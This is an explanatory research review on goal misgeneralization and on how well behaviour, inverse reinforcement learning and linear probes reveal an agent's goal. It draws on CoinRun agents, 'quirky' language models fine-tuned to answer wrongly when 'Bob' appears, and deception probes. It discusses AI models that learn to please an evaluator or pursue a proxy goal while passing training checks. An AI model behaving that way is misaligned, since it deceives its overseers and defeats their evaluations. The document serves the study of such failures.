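Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for example on code written to hide its faults. Training is then ambiguous between telling the truth and agreeing with the evaluator, and Lemma 1 applies. If training is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce an evaluation simulator. So if every training label is corrected, dishonesty is no longer certain, but it is still possible.

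### Whether training is indifferent

Lemma 1 and Theorem 5.2 assume that training is indifferent between agents that are equally capable on the training distributions. Theorem 5.1 doesn't need this assumption, because there the reward itself favours the simulator. Given the assumption, the conclusion follows almost immediately, since if training may produce any capable agent, and one of those agents is bad, it may produce a bad one. The abstract goes further and claims that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 does not prove that for training that isn't indifferent.

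Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Their theorem can therefore still apply even though gradient descent has inductive biases and real training is almost certainly not indifferent in the literal sense. To avoid the theorem's conclusion, a developer would need good reason to believe that training favours the honest agent, and scores on the ambiguous data can't provide that reason.

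Knowledge of a training procedure's bias might come from studying how training generalizes, as Brown and Young did when they tested the maze agents from each training sequence in more than 250 new environments. But a known bias can favour the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents ran to the end of the level in repeated training runs, which suggests that the procedure strongly favoured the proxy. The theorem wouldn't apply to a procedure with such a bias, and its designers still wouldn't get the goal they intended.

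### What behaviour reveals about a reward

After training, a researcher could try to work out an agent's goal by watching it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* studies how to infer the reward function an agent pursues from its behaviour. Many reward functions fit any given behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for this.

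*Representational* unidentifiability is mostly harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so they differ only in units. Amin and Singh also include in this category the fact that a constant reward makes any behaviour optimal. *Experimental* unidentifiability is the CoinRun problem. Two substantively different rewards can both explain everything the agent has done in the environments so far.

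Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Observing the agent in that maze can't distinguish these possibilities, but rearranging the walls can. A further maze shows how much y is worth, because the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

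Amin and Singh prove that well-chosen environments can remove experimental unidentifiability entirely. The number needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the tolerated error. The experimenter first finds the agent's best state by pairing up the candidates and letting the agent choose within each pair, which halves the candidates each time, and finds the worst state the same way. The agent then chooses between staying in a given state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's value. Each environment can test all the remaining states at once. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments: 7 to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 to value the rest.

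The proof assumes an agent that behaves optimally and an experimenter who can rewire the environment at will, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They also ran simulations on a 10 by 10 grid in which the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of many methods misjudged the worth of at least one square by more than 5.

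More data from the same environment would not have fixed this. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited expert behaviour in one environment leaves the reward open up to a "potential", an arbitrary function Φ of the state. The alternative reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and β discounts the future. The agent gets a bonus for being in a state and pays, on average, for the bonus it is about to get in the next one. Over a whole path the payments cancel, apart from the bonus at the start, so the agent's choices stay the same. But the expected value depends on how the environment responds to actions. In an environment that responds differently the payments may no longer cancel, which is why a new environment can help when more data can't.

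The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where learning in the first identifies a reward that works in both, while learning in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

### What behaviour still bounds

An agent's observed behaviour may narrow down its next choice without determining it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can conclude about an agent in a new environment if the agent maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old one.

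In their example, a medical AI is given a patient's blood pressure and chooses between treatments 0 and 1, with the goal of a good outcome. The hospital then considers using it for patients who take a second drug that fixes blood pressure at a level z. Two models of the world fit all the AI's earlier experience. In one, treatment 1 succeeds for these new patients with probability 0.8 and treatment 0 with probability 0.2. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds with probability 0.4 and treatment 0 with probability 0.8. An observer can't tell which model the AI uses, and so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

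The observer does learn something, though. Let the *preference gap* be the AI's expected utility from treatment 1 minus that from treatment 0. Before any observation the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Bellot and colleagues show that it is at least

P₁(z, good) + P₀(z, bad) − 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under each treatment. Here that comes to 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and a matching calculation gives an upper limit of 0.8. Since the range includes both signs, neither treatment is ruled out. Observations from more environments can tighten the limits.

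The formula also shows why ordinary CoinRun levels reveal so little. Suppose the agent makes a single decision when it comes to a coin in mid-level, either to take it or to run on, and let z mean "the coin is in mid-level". As z gets rarer in training, both probabilities approach 0 and the lower limit approaches −1, where it is uninformative.

All this assumes that the observer knows which utility the agent maximizes, which is in doubt in goal misgeneralization. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that has adopted its own idea of a good outcome. If that idea has no known relation to what is actually good, the gap can again be anything from −1 to 1, and observers can infer nothing about the AI's choices in a new environment. If the AI's idea agrees with at least 90% of the outcomes that are actually good, the gap is between −0.64 and 0.82. So observers can use behaviour to put bounds on what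 an agent with a proxy goal will do, but only if they assume something about the proxy.

### What looking inside the network could add

Two agents that behave identically in training may compute their choices differently. The limits on what behaviour can reveal therefore don't rule out methods that examine the computation, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback in training. Christiano and colleagues had already concluded that information beyond behaviour "seems necessary", since many reporters do well in training and some behave badly elsewhere. Whether a difference in goals always leaves a detectable internal trace is a separate problem.

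Reading activations is not enough to make a probe the kind of method that the theorems leave room for. The ELK reporter had access to the predictor's whole internal computation and still became a human simulator. A method also needs information about which internal pattern belongs to which goal.

Suppose agent A pursues the coin, agent B pursues the level end, and both play ordinary levels perfectly. A researcher who doesn't know which is which fits a coin probe to each, and finds that it is 99% accurate on A and 96% on B. This difference between the networks is real, and nobody could have found it by watching the agents play. But a level-end probe would get the same scores, because its labels are the same, so the researcher still doesn't know which agent pursues the coin. Finding out would take further knowledge, such as how the probe scores on other agents whose goals are already known.

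Using the probe in training has the same problem. A developer who kept only the agents with the highest probe scores would keep A, so training would now distinguish A from B. But if B had happened to score higher, the same rule would have kept B.

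## What probes pick up when two labels coincide: measurements

A probe fitted on data where two labels coincide may follow either label, or a mixture of both, when they differ. Researchers can find out which by testing the probe on cases where the labels differ and the correct value of each is already known. The result has varied with the network, the layer and the method of fitting the probe.

### Sentences with a built-in correlation

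Mueller and colleagues generated their own sentences so they could control how strongly two concepts were correlated. A grammar with random choices produced 382,459 training sentences, such as "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings." Each was labeled for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). The researchers then increased the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in steps, and ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

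At each step they fitted a logistic probe for every concept value and tested it on sentences in which the concepts were independent. They scored each probe by the correlation between its output and the true label, then averaged these scores over the concepts. The models held information about each concept, since linear probes for single concepts were almost perfectly accurate on their own concept and at chance on the others.

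The probes' average score held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and declined after that. For a different pair, past tense and passive voice, it dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9. When two yes-or-no labels are each "yes" half the time, a correlation of ρ means they differ in (1 − ρ)/2 of cases. So a correlation of 0.5 leaves a quarter of the sentences to separate the two concepts, and a correlation of 0.9 leaves one in twenty. A couple of separating examples may be enough in theory, but the scores of ordinary logistic probes fell even with far more than that.

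Mueller and colleagues also tested *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn without labels to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. One variant, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from the difference between the activations of two sentences. Probes generally scored much higher than the autoencoders at correlations up to 0.9. But the shift autoencoders' average score stayed level up to a correlation of 1.0, as expected from a theorem about them.

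Taking differences doesn't by itself avoid the problem of coinciding labels, which the paper acknowledges in its caveat about complete correlation. If two labels match in every sentence, then whenever one changes between two sentences, the other changes too, so something else must have kept the score up.

The data may still have separated the concepts a little. According to the paper, the grammar drew sentiment evenly for sentences that weren't about science and made positive sentiment more frequent for those that were. Suppose a quarter of the sentences are about science and all of those are positive. Then a third of the rest are positive, so a quarter of all sentences are positive without being about science, and the correlation is only about 0.58. Mueller and colleagues say that they chose the set of sentences closest to the target correlation, which suggests that they dropped most or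 all of the positive sentences that weren't about science, but this isn't certain from their description.

Even with none of them left, the words would still vary, because the grammar fills its slots from lists. One positive science sentence may differ from another in its word of praise, its scientific noun, or both. A method that learns from activations alone can pick up that variation and give praise and science separate features. A probe gets the same label for both, so its training does not require it to separate them. If this is what happened, the autoencoder succeeded because the two concepts coincided only in the labels.

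The average is also insensitive to changes in a few scores. It gives the four concepts equal weight and splits each concept's weight among its values, so positive sentiment counts for 1/12 and science for 1/16, about 15% together. If the scores for both fell by 0.4, the average would fall by only 0.06. Someone also still has to match features to concepts. Mueller and colleagues did this using each feature's correlation with the labels in a training set. If two concepts have identical labels in that set, both get the same feature, and no single feature can track both well in test sentences where the concepts are independent.

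A good score didn't mean that a feature controlled its concept cleanly, either. The researchers set single features to five times their usual maximum and measured how the model's final layer changed. With shift autoencoders trained at a correlation of 0.9, the effect on the intended concept was on average half as large as the combined effect on unrelated concepts in Pythia, and about a third as large in Gemma. The figures were no better at a correlation of 0.1, so the correlation in the training data can't explain this.

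### Why a probe uses a feature it does not need

The probes get worse between 0.5 and 1.0, even though some sentences still separate the concepts and a probe that used only the right one would make no more mistakes, and possibly fewer. The theorem of Kumar and colleagues offers an explanation. The correlated feature needs to predict the label only for the training points closest to the boundary of the clean probe, which uses only the concept. The proof tilts this probe slightly towards the other feature. This moves the closest points away from the boundary, and the other points are far enough from it that the margin still grows.

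In a small example, the first activation is positive when the coin is near and increases as the coin gets nearer. The second does the same for the level end. The first four rows of the table show the activations for four training states. The clean probe has weights (1, 0) and the maximum-margin probe has weights (0.5, 0.5), both with b = 0.

| State | Activations | Coin near? | Score of clean probe | Score of maximum-margin probe |
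|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Training | (3, −1) | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Training | (−1, −1) | no | −1 | −1 |
| Training | (−3, 1) | no | −3 | −1 |
| New | (1, −2) | yes | 1 | −0.5 |

Two of the four training states are separating states, and the coin activation alone classifies all four correctly. The maximum-margin probe still gives the two activations equal weight, because that increases the boundary's distance from the nearest training states from 1 to about 1.41. The probe then gives the wrong answer in the new state, where the coin is only just in range and the level end is far away. The separating states were too easy to prevent this error, and would have had to include a case like the new one.

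Real probes may not meet the theorem's conditions, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments. They used a procedure that removes a concept from a network by fitting a probe for it, deleting the direction the probe uses, and repeating. If the probes detect only the concept, this procedure should not harm a classifier that never used the concept. In one synthetic task, a classifier detected number words such as "fifteen", and the concept to remove was sentence length.

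The classifier did not use length at first, but repeatedly removing length information eventually reduced it to guessing. This happened at every level of correlation, so repeated removal does some damage on its own. The damage came sooner when length and number words were more closely correlated, as one would expect if the probes for length were also picking up number words. When the two labels agreed in 80% of the sentences, the classifier had come to depend on length by the time its accuracy dropped, and changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 points.

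The pattern was similar when the task was to judge whether one real sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words like "nobody" and "never". The classifier's accuracy fell to chance unless negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data.

### Probes for horses, trained without horses

In photographs, nobody sets how often features occur together, and researchers may not know which ones do. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke studied probes for 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in the image classifier ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 images that contained the object and 50 that didn't. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on new images, where guessing would give 50%.

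They then trained probes only on images without the object. For "horse", they ran the ordinary horse probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one. They labelled these "horse" and trained a second probe to tell them from other horseless images. On real test images of horses and other things, such probes were right 74% of the time on average. The two probes' directions were also alike, with a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the probes for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar rooms, was only 0.44.

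Some of that similarity arises because the first probe was used to choose the second one's training images. Also, an image that a horse probe misclassifies as a horse might show a cow, so the probe may be responding to legs and coat rather than background. The 74% therefore shows that a probe can come within 7 points of the usual score without training on a single correct example of its concept, but not that the ordinary probe gets most of its accuracy from scenery.

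Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ran a more direct test by cutting the objects out of the test images and pasting them on random backgrounds. Standard probes scored 82.9% on the original images and 55.1% on the altered ones. Pasted images look unnatural, and the network itself may have handled them badly, but that can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also trained probes with outlines of the objects, penalizing them for using evidence from the background. These probes scored lower on the original images, at 63.3%, but higher on the altered ones, at 59.0%.

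Visualising what the probes responded to gave similar results. Images that the researchers optimised to raise the car probe's output contained road and vegetation. Maps of which parts of a photograph raised a probe's output showed that probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners, perhaps to check for sky. In the standard probes, only about 16% of the positive evidence came from the region containing the object.

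Even if every car in the data stands on a road, such maps can show a person that the probe is using the road instead of the car, which accuracy can't show. The car and the road occupy different parts of the picture, and the person supplies the missing information by recognising the car. In the later layers of an image network, though, the activations at one position depend on a large area of the image, so a highlighted patch of car may carry information about the road. Maps are also much less useful for separating the coin from the level end in CoinRun, because the two are in the same column in training.

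How the probe is fitted also matters when separating examples are available but rare. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried a probe that takes the average activations on images with the object minus the average on images without it. It did well with few images but gained little from more of them. If 99 of 100 horses stand on grass, the one on a beach hardly changes the average. A logistic probe can move its boundary to classify that one horse correctly. In their tests, the logistic probe's accuracy kept improving with more images.

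### Quirky language models

The evidence so far favours pessimism about whether probes follow the right label, but some have done so even though their scores did not guarantee it. In 2023, researchers fine-tuned a set of "quirky" language models on 12 datasets to test whether probes can recover the correct answer from a model's activations when its output is wrong. They trained the models to answer questions correctly unless the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to make systematic errors when it did.

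The researchers fitted linear probes in the truthful contexts, where the right answer and the model's output agree. When the prompt contains "Bob", the two differ, and a probe that has learned to predict the model's output will repeat the model's errors.

The probes usually followed the truth, especially in the middle layers. This may be because the model first works out the right answer and only later changes it into the one it will give, so a probe in the middle layers reads the answer before the change. If so, there is also reason to be cautious with probes near the output.

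The best method was logistic regression on *contrast pairs*. The model reads each question twice, with opposite answers attached, and the probe uses both sets of activations. This cancels much of what the two versions share, such as the topic. The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The model's own output has a high AUROC in truthful contexts and a low one in untruthful contexts, and the method recovered 89% of that gap. If the output's AUROC were 0.95 in truthful contexts and 0.15 in untruthful ones, the probe's AUROC in the untruthful contexts would be about 0.86.

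The figure fell to 75% on questions harder than those used to fit the probe. This result is more relevant to anybody who hopes to check a model on questions that people can't answer, since the labelled examples will come from easier questions. On the same invented scale, the probe would score 0.75, which is much better than believing the model but leaves many errors.

A detector that learns what the model's internal computation normally looks like and flags departures from it picked out untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. Its warnings don't provide the right answer. The score may also partly reflect the experiment's design, because the name "Bob" and the untruthful behaviour always occur together, so a detector that responded to any change the name causes in the network would also score well.

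The quirky models may also have been a relatively easy case for truth because, in the truthful contexts, the right answer coincides with the model's output but not with every other proxy. Bob's errors are systematic, so one can work out how he would answer a question that doesn't mention him. Where his answer would differ from the truth, the training data already separate the truth from Bob's opinion. Any mistakes the model made in the truthful contexts would also separate the truth from its output.

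### When the model's own answer is easier to read

Whether another model would favour the truth depends on how it stores the two answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares two kinds of linear probe at every layer of ordinary language models. One learns to predict the correct option, and the other learns to predict the option the model will choose. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 65.2% of the science and technology questions from the MMLU test correctly, so the two labels differed on about a third of them and each probe had many examples that distinguished the labels.

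The probes for the model's own choice were more accurate than those for the correct option, often above 90%. On the MMLU questions, the probe for the correct option was right only 0.2 points more often than the model itself. Part of the gap between the two kinds of probe is expected, because the model always chooses an answer but its activations may not encode which option is correct. Still, both kinds use activations from the same network, and the model's choice was easier to find in them.

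Suppose a researcher kept only the questions that Qwen answered correctly. The labels for the truth and for the model's choice would then be identical, so a probe could fit them using the pattern for either one. If the pattern for the model's choice is stronger in the activations, a wide-margin probe will tend towards it, as it tends towards the more strongly stored coordinate in the example with the coin and the end of the level. This would be the opposite of the result in the quirky models, but accuracy on the selected questions would be just as high.

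Even the transfer test is harder to set up for deception because, as Smith and colleagues describe, reliably labelled examples are scarce. If a probe trained on one set of role-played lies also works on another, it may have learned to detect either deception or role-play.

### Recognising a lucky probe

The probes' success with the quirky models shows that, in those models' middle layers, the truth was available in a form that led logistic regression to track it rather than the model's output. The researchers know this because they tested the probes with "Bob" in the prompt and had the right answers to compare with the probes' predictions.

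Without those tests, there would have been no way to tell a probe that reads the truth from one that reads the model's output. Probes fitted with different random seeds may agree only because they share the same inductive bias, so their agreement is not enough to show that the probing succeeded.

A researcher could instead rely on past results. If middle-layer probes have tracked the truth in a dozen models, that is some reason to trust one in the next model. But those results come from questions where the truth and the model's output differed, and they apply to the new model only if it stores truth and output in a similar way. The quirky models learned their errors through fine-tuning, and a single name triggers them. A model that learned over long training to give whatever answer people rate highly might not keep the true answer and its own answer apart in the same layers, and a probe's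 score on questions where the two agree wouldn't reveal the difference.

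## Whether a feature is present, used or pursued: evidence from CoinRun agents

Suppose a researcher fits a coin probe to states from levels with moved coins, and the probe also tracks the coin in new states that separate it from the proxy. The probe is then correctly named, because it detects the coin. But this doesn't tell the researcher whether the agent's goal is to reach the coin, since an agent can detect a coin without pursuing it.

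### Three claims about the coin

A coin probe might be evidence for three claims. The coin is *present* in a network if the activations contain information about it. It is *used* if the agent's choices depend on that information. It is *pursued* if the agent acts to reach the coin, wherever it is.

Information can be present without being used, because a layer may give no weight to some of the numbers it receives. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a likely case, in which a probe on a reinforcement learning agent predicted which corridor the agent's partner would choose. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.903 out of a possible 1, but the agent's policy did not seem to use the direction the probe had found.

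An agent can also use information about an object without pursuing that object. A CoinRun agent needs to know where the saws are so that it can jump over them. Similarly, the coin is close to the final wall on ordinary levels, so an agent heading for the wall might use the coin to time its last jump.

The table compares three invented agents with the same early layers. Any image produces the same early-layer activations in all three, and they differ only in what their later layers do.

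| Agent | What the later layers do | Accuracy of the coin probe | Does erasing the coin information change an action? | Destination when the coin is in mid-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Run right, ignoring the coin | 100% | No | Level end |
| B | Run right, and jump when the coin is near | 100% | Yes | Level end |
| C | Head for the coin | 100% | Yes | Coin |

The coin probe gets the same score on each agent, even if every state in its data is a separating state. The score depends only on the activations h(s) and the labels y(s), while the agent's action also depends on the weights of the later layers, which don't affect the score. The probe's accuracy on separating states can therefore show only that the coin is present in the activations. In real networks, training shapes the early layers too, so agents that pursue coins may tend to encode them more clearly. If someone established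 this tendency, a high score would be some evidence of pursuit.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers describes this as a general problem for probes, which rely on information (how activity correlates with the state of the world) and leave out use (what the activity does further on in the system). Researchers can test for use by intervening. In his example, researchers took a network trained on the board game Othello and fitted probes for the contents of each square. They then changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on one square to the pattern for a white tile, and the network's moves became more appropriate to a white tile.

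A common intervention erases one direction v from the activations:

h′ = h − ((v · h) / ‖v‖²) v

If h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 1). The coordinate along v becomes zero and everything at right angles to v stays the same. If the agent acts differently on h′, it uses something that lies along v. If it acts the same, it may still read information about the coin from another direction or from several at once.

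Erasing the coin information would change the behaviour of both B and C, so it can't show which of them pursues the coin. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a formal test for that and applies it to CoinRun. Roughly, an agent intended to get the coin if it would have acted differently had the coin been guaranteed anyway. The usual CoinRun agent would still run to the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent that has learned to collect coins anywhere stops heading for the end when a coin is directly in front of it, so it passes. The test compares what an agent does in altered situations, so nobody could apply it using ordinary levels alone.

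### A coin detector on ordinary levels

In 2020, researchers published a detailed study of a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels for about two billion time steps. It failed to complete only about one level in 200. The network is an *actor-critic*, which computes two outputs from each image. The *actor* gives a probability for each action, and the *critic* gives a single number, the *value*, which estimates future reward. Since the agent is rewarded only for taking the coin, the value is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level, with later successes counting slightly less.

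The researchers wanted to know which objects the critic responded to. They used *attribution*, which divides the credit for an output among the activations of a hidden layer. Let a be the layer's activations and F(a) the value that the rest of the network computes from them. The credit for activation i is

credit_i = a_i ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂a_i dα

In practice, computing the credit for activation i means scaling the whole layer from zero to its actual activations in small steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the value is to activation i, and multiplying the average sensitivity by a_i. The credits add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the actual value and the value with the layer at zero.

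The researchers then looked for a few directions that captured most of the credit. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, these directions corresponded to objects such as saws, enemies and coins. Coins generally raised the value. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, was apparently detected as a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98% for one time step.

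These results support the claim that the agent had a coin detector and that the critic used it on ordinary levels. They don't show whether or how the actor used it, so they don't establish that the agent was pursuing the coin.

The researchers also edited the network's weights to erase the saw direction, using the same calculation as above, and tested how the agent then acted. The share of levels that the agent failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on that direction. Making saws invisible raised the failure rate to 32.20%, so the network also had other ways of detecting them. The researchers made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but reported none for coins.

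They also noticed that the credits may be misleading, because every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value ought to rise by two points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall, or give both points to the wall. All three produce the same value on ordinary levels, so how much credit the coin gets may be an accident of training. A probe has the same problem when it divides weight between two activations that always agree.

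### The same network with the coin moved

In 2021, the team that had moved the coin in its own experiments tested the published network on levels with the coin placed at random. Like the team's own network, it took the coin only if it happened to run into it. So the clear, positive coin credits on ordinary levels had come from an agent that did not pursue the coin.

The team then repeated the attribution on levels with moved coins, where the coin generally no longer received positive credit. One direction had clearly picked out coins on ordinary levels, but no direction on the new levels picked them out regardless of their surroundings. Several responded to coins, but also to saws or coloured ground. The network still seemed sensitive to the coin in some way, and the team described these results as somewhat inconclusive.

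Part of the change may come from the method. The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in a corner of the image. The moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which has no such squares, so the new images differed from the training images in more than the coin's position. The team also recomputed the directions from the moved-coin levels. Since the method selects directions by their importance to the value, it could have missed a coin direction that was still active but had less influence on the value.

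A better comparison would take the coin direction found in the ordinary levels and measure that same direction in the new ones. This would separate two changes, both of which may have happened. If the direction became less active near a moved coin, the early layers would be failing to detect a coin away from its usual wall, and the coin feature would be less present. If it stayed active but received less credit, the feature would still be present and the critic would be using it less.

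None of this affects the behavioural result. Whatever became of the coin detector, the agent ran past the coin.

### What the critic values and where the actor goes

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tested their own agent's critic more directly. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the average value the critic assigned to them. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In maps of the pixels that most affected the value, the final wall was highlighted at least as much as the coin.

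This result is compatible with the jump from 95% to 98% in the 2020 study, because the two come from different networks and the jump happened in a single frame. An average over many images could also hide a small effect. The comparison measures the critic's use of the coin, so it doesn't show whether the coin was present in the activations.

Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic with the actor. In their method, the critic's estimates help determine how the actor changes during training, but only the actor's output selects actions when the agent plays. The two can therefore come to favour different things, as long as those things coincide in training.

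The researchers made the final wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and continued to the right. If its chance of stopping there were above about 2.6%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of continuing all 114 times. The critic's value was highest just before the wall, where the coin stands in training, but the agent moved on from that spot.

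The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but the critic's output tracked the wall and the actor went right. This complicates any claim that a feature is "used", because a level-end probe on layers that feed both outputs might be accurate, and erasing its direction might lower the value estimate without changing any action. The critic estimates how good a state is, but treating its output as evidence of the agent's goal would have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would stop at the wall.

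The actor may still have had a slight tendency towards the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent took a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The gap is small, and most of the coins were evidently in the agent's path. In one recorded level, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind it. An agent trained by a different method went back for the coin in the same situation, so returning was possible.

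### Help requests as indirect evidence

An agent might run past the coin because it does not detect the coin at all. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* that this was probably the case, based on when an agent needed help.

They put a standard CoinRun agent on levels with moved coins and let it hand control to an expert agent trained on such levels. In their first experiments, the standard agent asked for help when it was uncertain. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin mid-level. They also tried a detector that called for help when the agent's activations looked unusual, but its requests showed no connection with coins appearing mid-level.

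Finally, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on moved-coin levels to decide at each step which of the agents should act. The controller that saw the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and 0% of the time when it was absent. The controller that saw only the activations of the standard agent's second-to-last layer called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. This second controller seemed to call the expert near ledges, which is a good strategy on these levels because the coin is often on a ledge. They suggest that the standard agent's internal representations don't capture the coin's existence.

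The evidence is indirect because the controllers were trained to earn reward, not to detect coins. If a controller can do well by responding to ledges, training does little to teach it a faint coin signal, even if the signal is there. The experiment also tested only one layer, and an earlier layer might contain the coin.

A direct and straightforward test would be to fit a coin probe to each layer of a standard agent on levels with moved coins, and compare its accuracy with that of the same probe on an untrained network. No published study appears to have done this for a CoinRun agent. The behaviour is good evidence that these agents do not pursue the coin, but it is still unknown how much information about a moved coin their activations contain.

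### Probes for an agent's current target

The closest experiment used a different Procgen game, Heist, in which an agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red) to unlock the way to a gem. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, which summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, reports how accurately linear probes identified the item the agent was currently pursuing. Their accuracy was 99.3% in one of the later convolutional layers, 76.8% in the second fully connected layer, and at chance in the last layer. If probe accuracy also falls towards the end of the network in CoinRun agents, a test of the second-to-last layer could miss a coin that an earlier layer encodes.

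The label for these probes is the agent's target, which changes during play. In ordinary play, the target is always the earliest item in the order that is still in the maze, so the agent is after the green key exactly when the blue key is gone and the green key is still there. A probe fitted to ordinary play could therefore score 99.3% by reading which keys remain rather than the agent's goal.

Interventions in the same study provide evidence of use. In a maze with four arms and no locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researcher set the activations for three of the arms to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so the result does not depend on pushing the network into an extreme state. The agent still avoided the zeroed arms when the researcher shuffled the items. So the agent was using something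 like a map of places still worth visiting, and the intervention changed its destination without specifically acting on a representation of any key.

Adding a constant to every activation in a layer also redirected the agent. With an offset of +4.8 in the last convolutional layer, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time. The study's explanation is that these activations normally rise as the agent collects items, so the offset imitates a later stage of the game. This fits the idea that the network tracks progress through the game, though the offset might also work through a mechanism the agent doesn't normally use.

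### Whether the agent has a goal before the coin moves

There may seem to be no fact about an agent's goal until the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about thoughts. According to causal theories of content, a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox in bad light can cause the same thought. We want to say that the person has mistaken a fox for a dog, but the theory is equally compatible with the thought meaning "dog or fox", in which case the person has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces this *disjunction problem* to Jerry Fodor's work in 1984.

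Suppose a CoinRun agent has an internal state that becomes active at the end of ordinary levels and guides its final steps. The state might mean "coin", "level end", or "coin or level end". If it means "coin or level end", it is correct both at a moved coin and at the wall. This case is harder than that of dogs and foxes, which a person sometimes sees separately, because the agent never encounters the level end without a coin in training.

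One reply is that a sign means whatever causes it under normal conditions. A tree grows one ring in a normal year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though a very bad year might not produce a ring. Likewise, the thought means whatever causes it when the light is good and nothing blocks the view. This doesn't help with CoinRun, because the normal conditions there are ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the end of the level.

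Another reply is that a state means what it has the function of detecting. On *teleosemantic* theories, functions come from natural selection, which at first seems to exclude AI systems. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's broader account, which relaxes many of the evolutionary requirements. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is relevantly like evolution because both are optimization processes that provide a standard for whether a system is pursuing a goal normally or abnormally.

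On this view, one could argue that the CoinRun agent's function is to reach the coin, because the game rewards it for touching the coin. An agent that runs to the wall would then be malfunctioning. This answers the disjunction problem, but it describes what training was supposed to produce. The agent still runs past the coin, so anyone who predicted its behaviour from its function would be wrong.

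Fodor also objected that functions don't determine content precisely enough. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses this objection in connection with AI. The standard example is a frog that snaps at flies. If nearly all the small, dark, moving objects in its ancestors' environment were flies, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving objects were equally good for survival, so selection can't have favoured one over the other. CoinRun is an extreme version of this. If the designers had given the same reward for reaching the end of the level instead of the coin, every training episode would have had the same images, actions and rewards. With the same random seeds, training would have produced exactly the same network, even though the game's code was different.

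Fodor's own solution relies on how one cause depends on another. Foxes trigger the thought "dog" only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still trigger it if foxes stopped. To apply this to the agent, one would ask whether the level end would still attract it if the coin did not, and whether the coin would still attract it if the level end did not. Both questions are about states that separate the coin from the level end.

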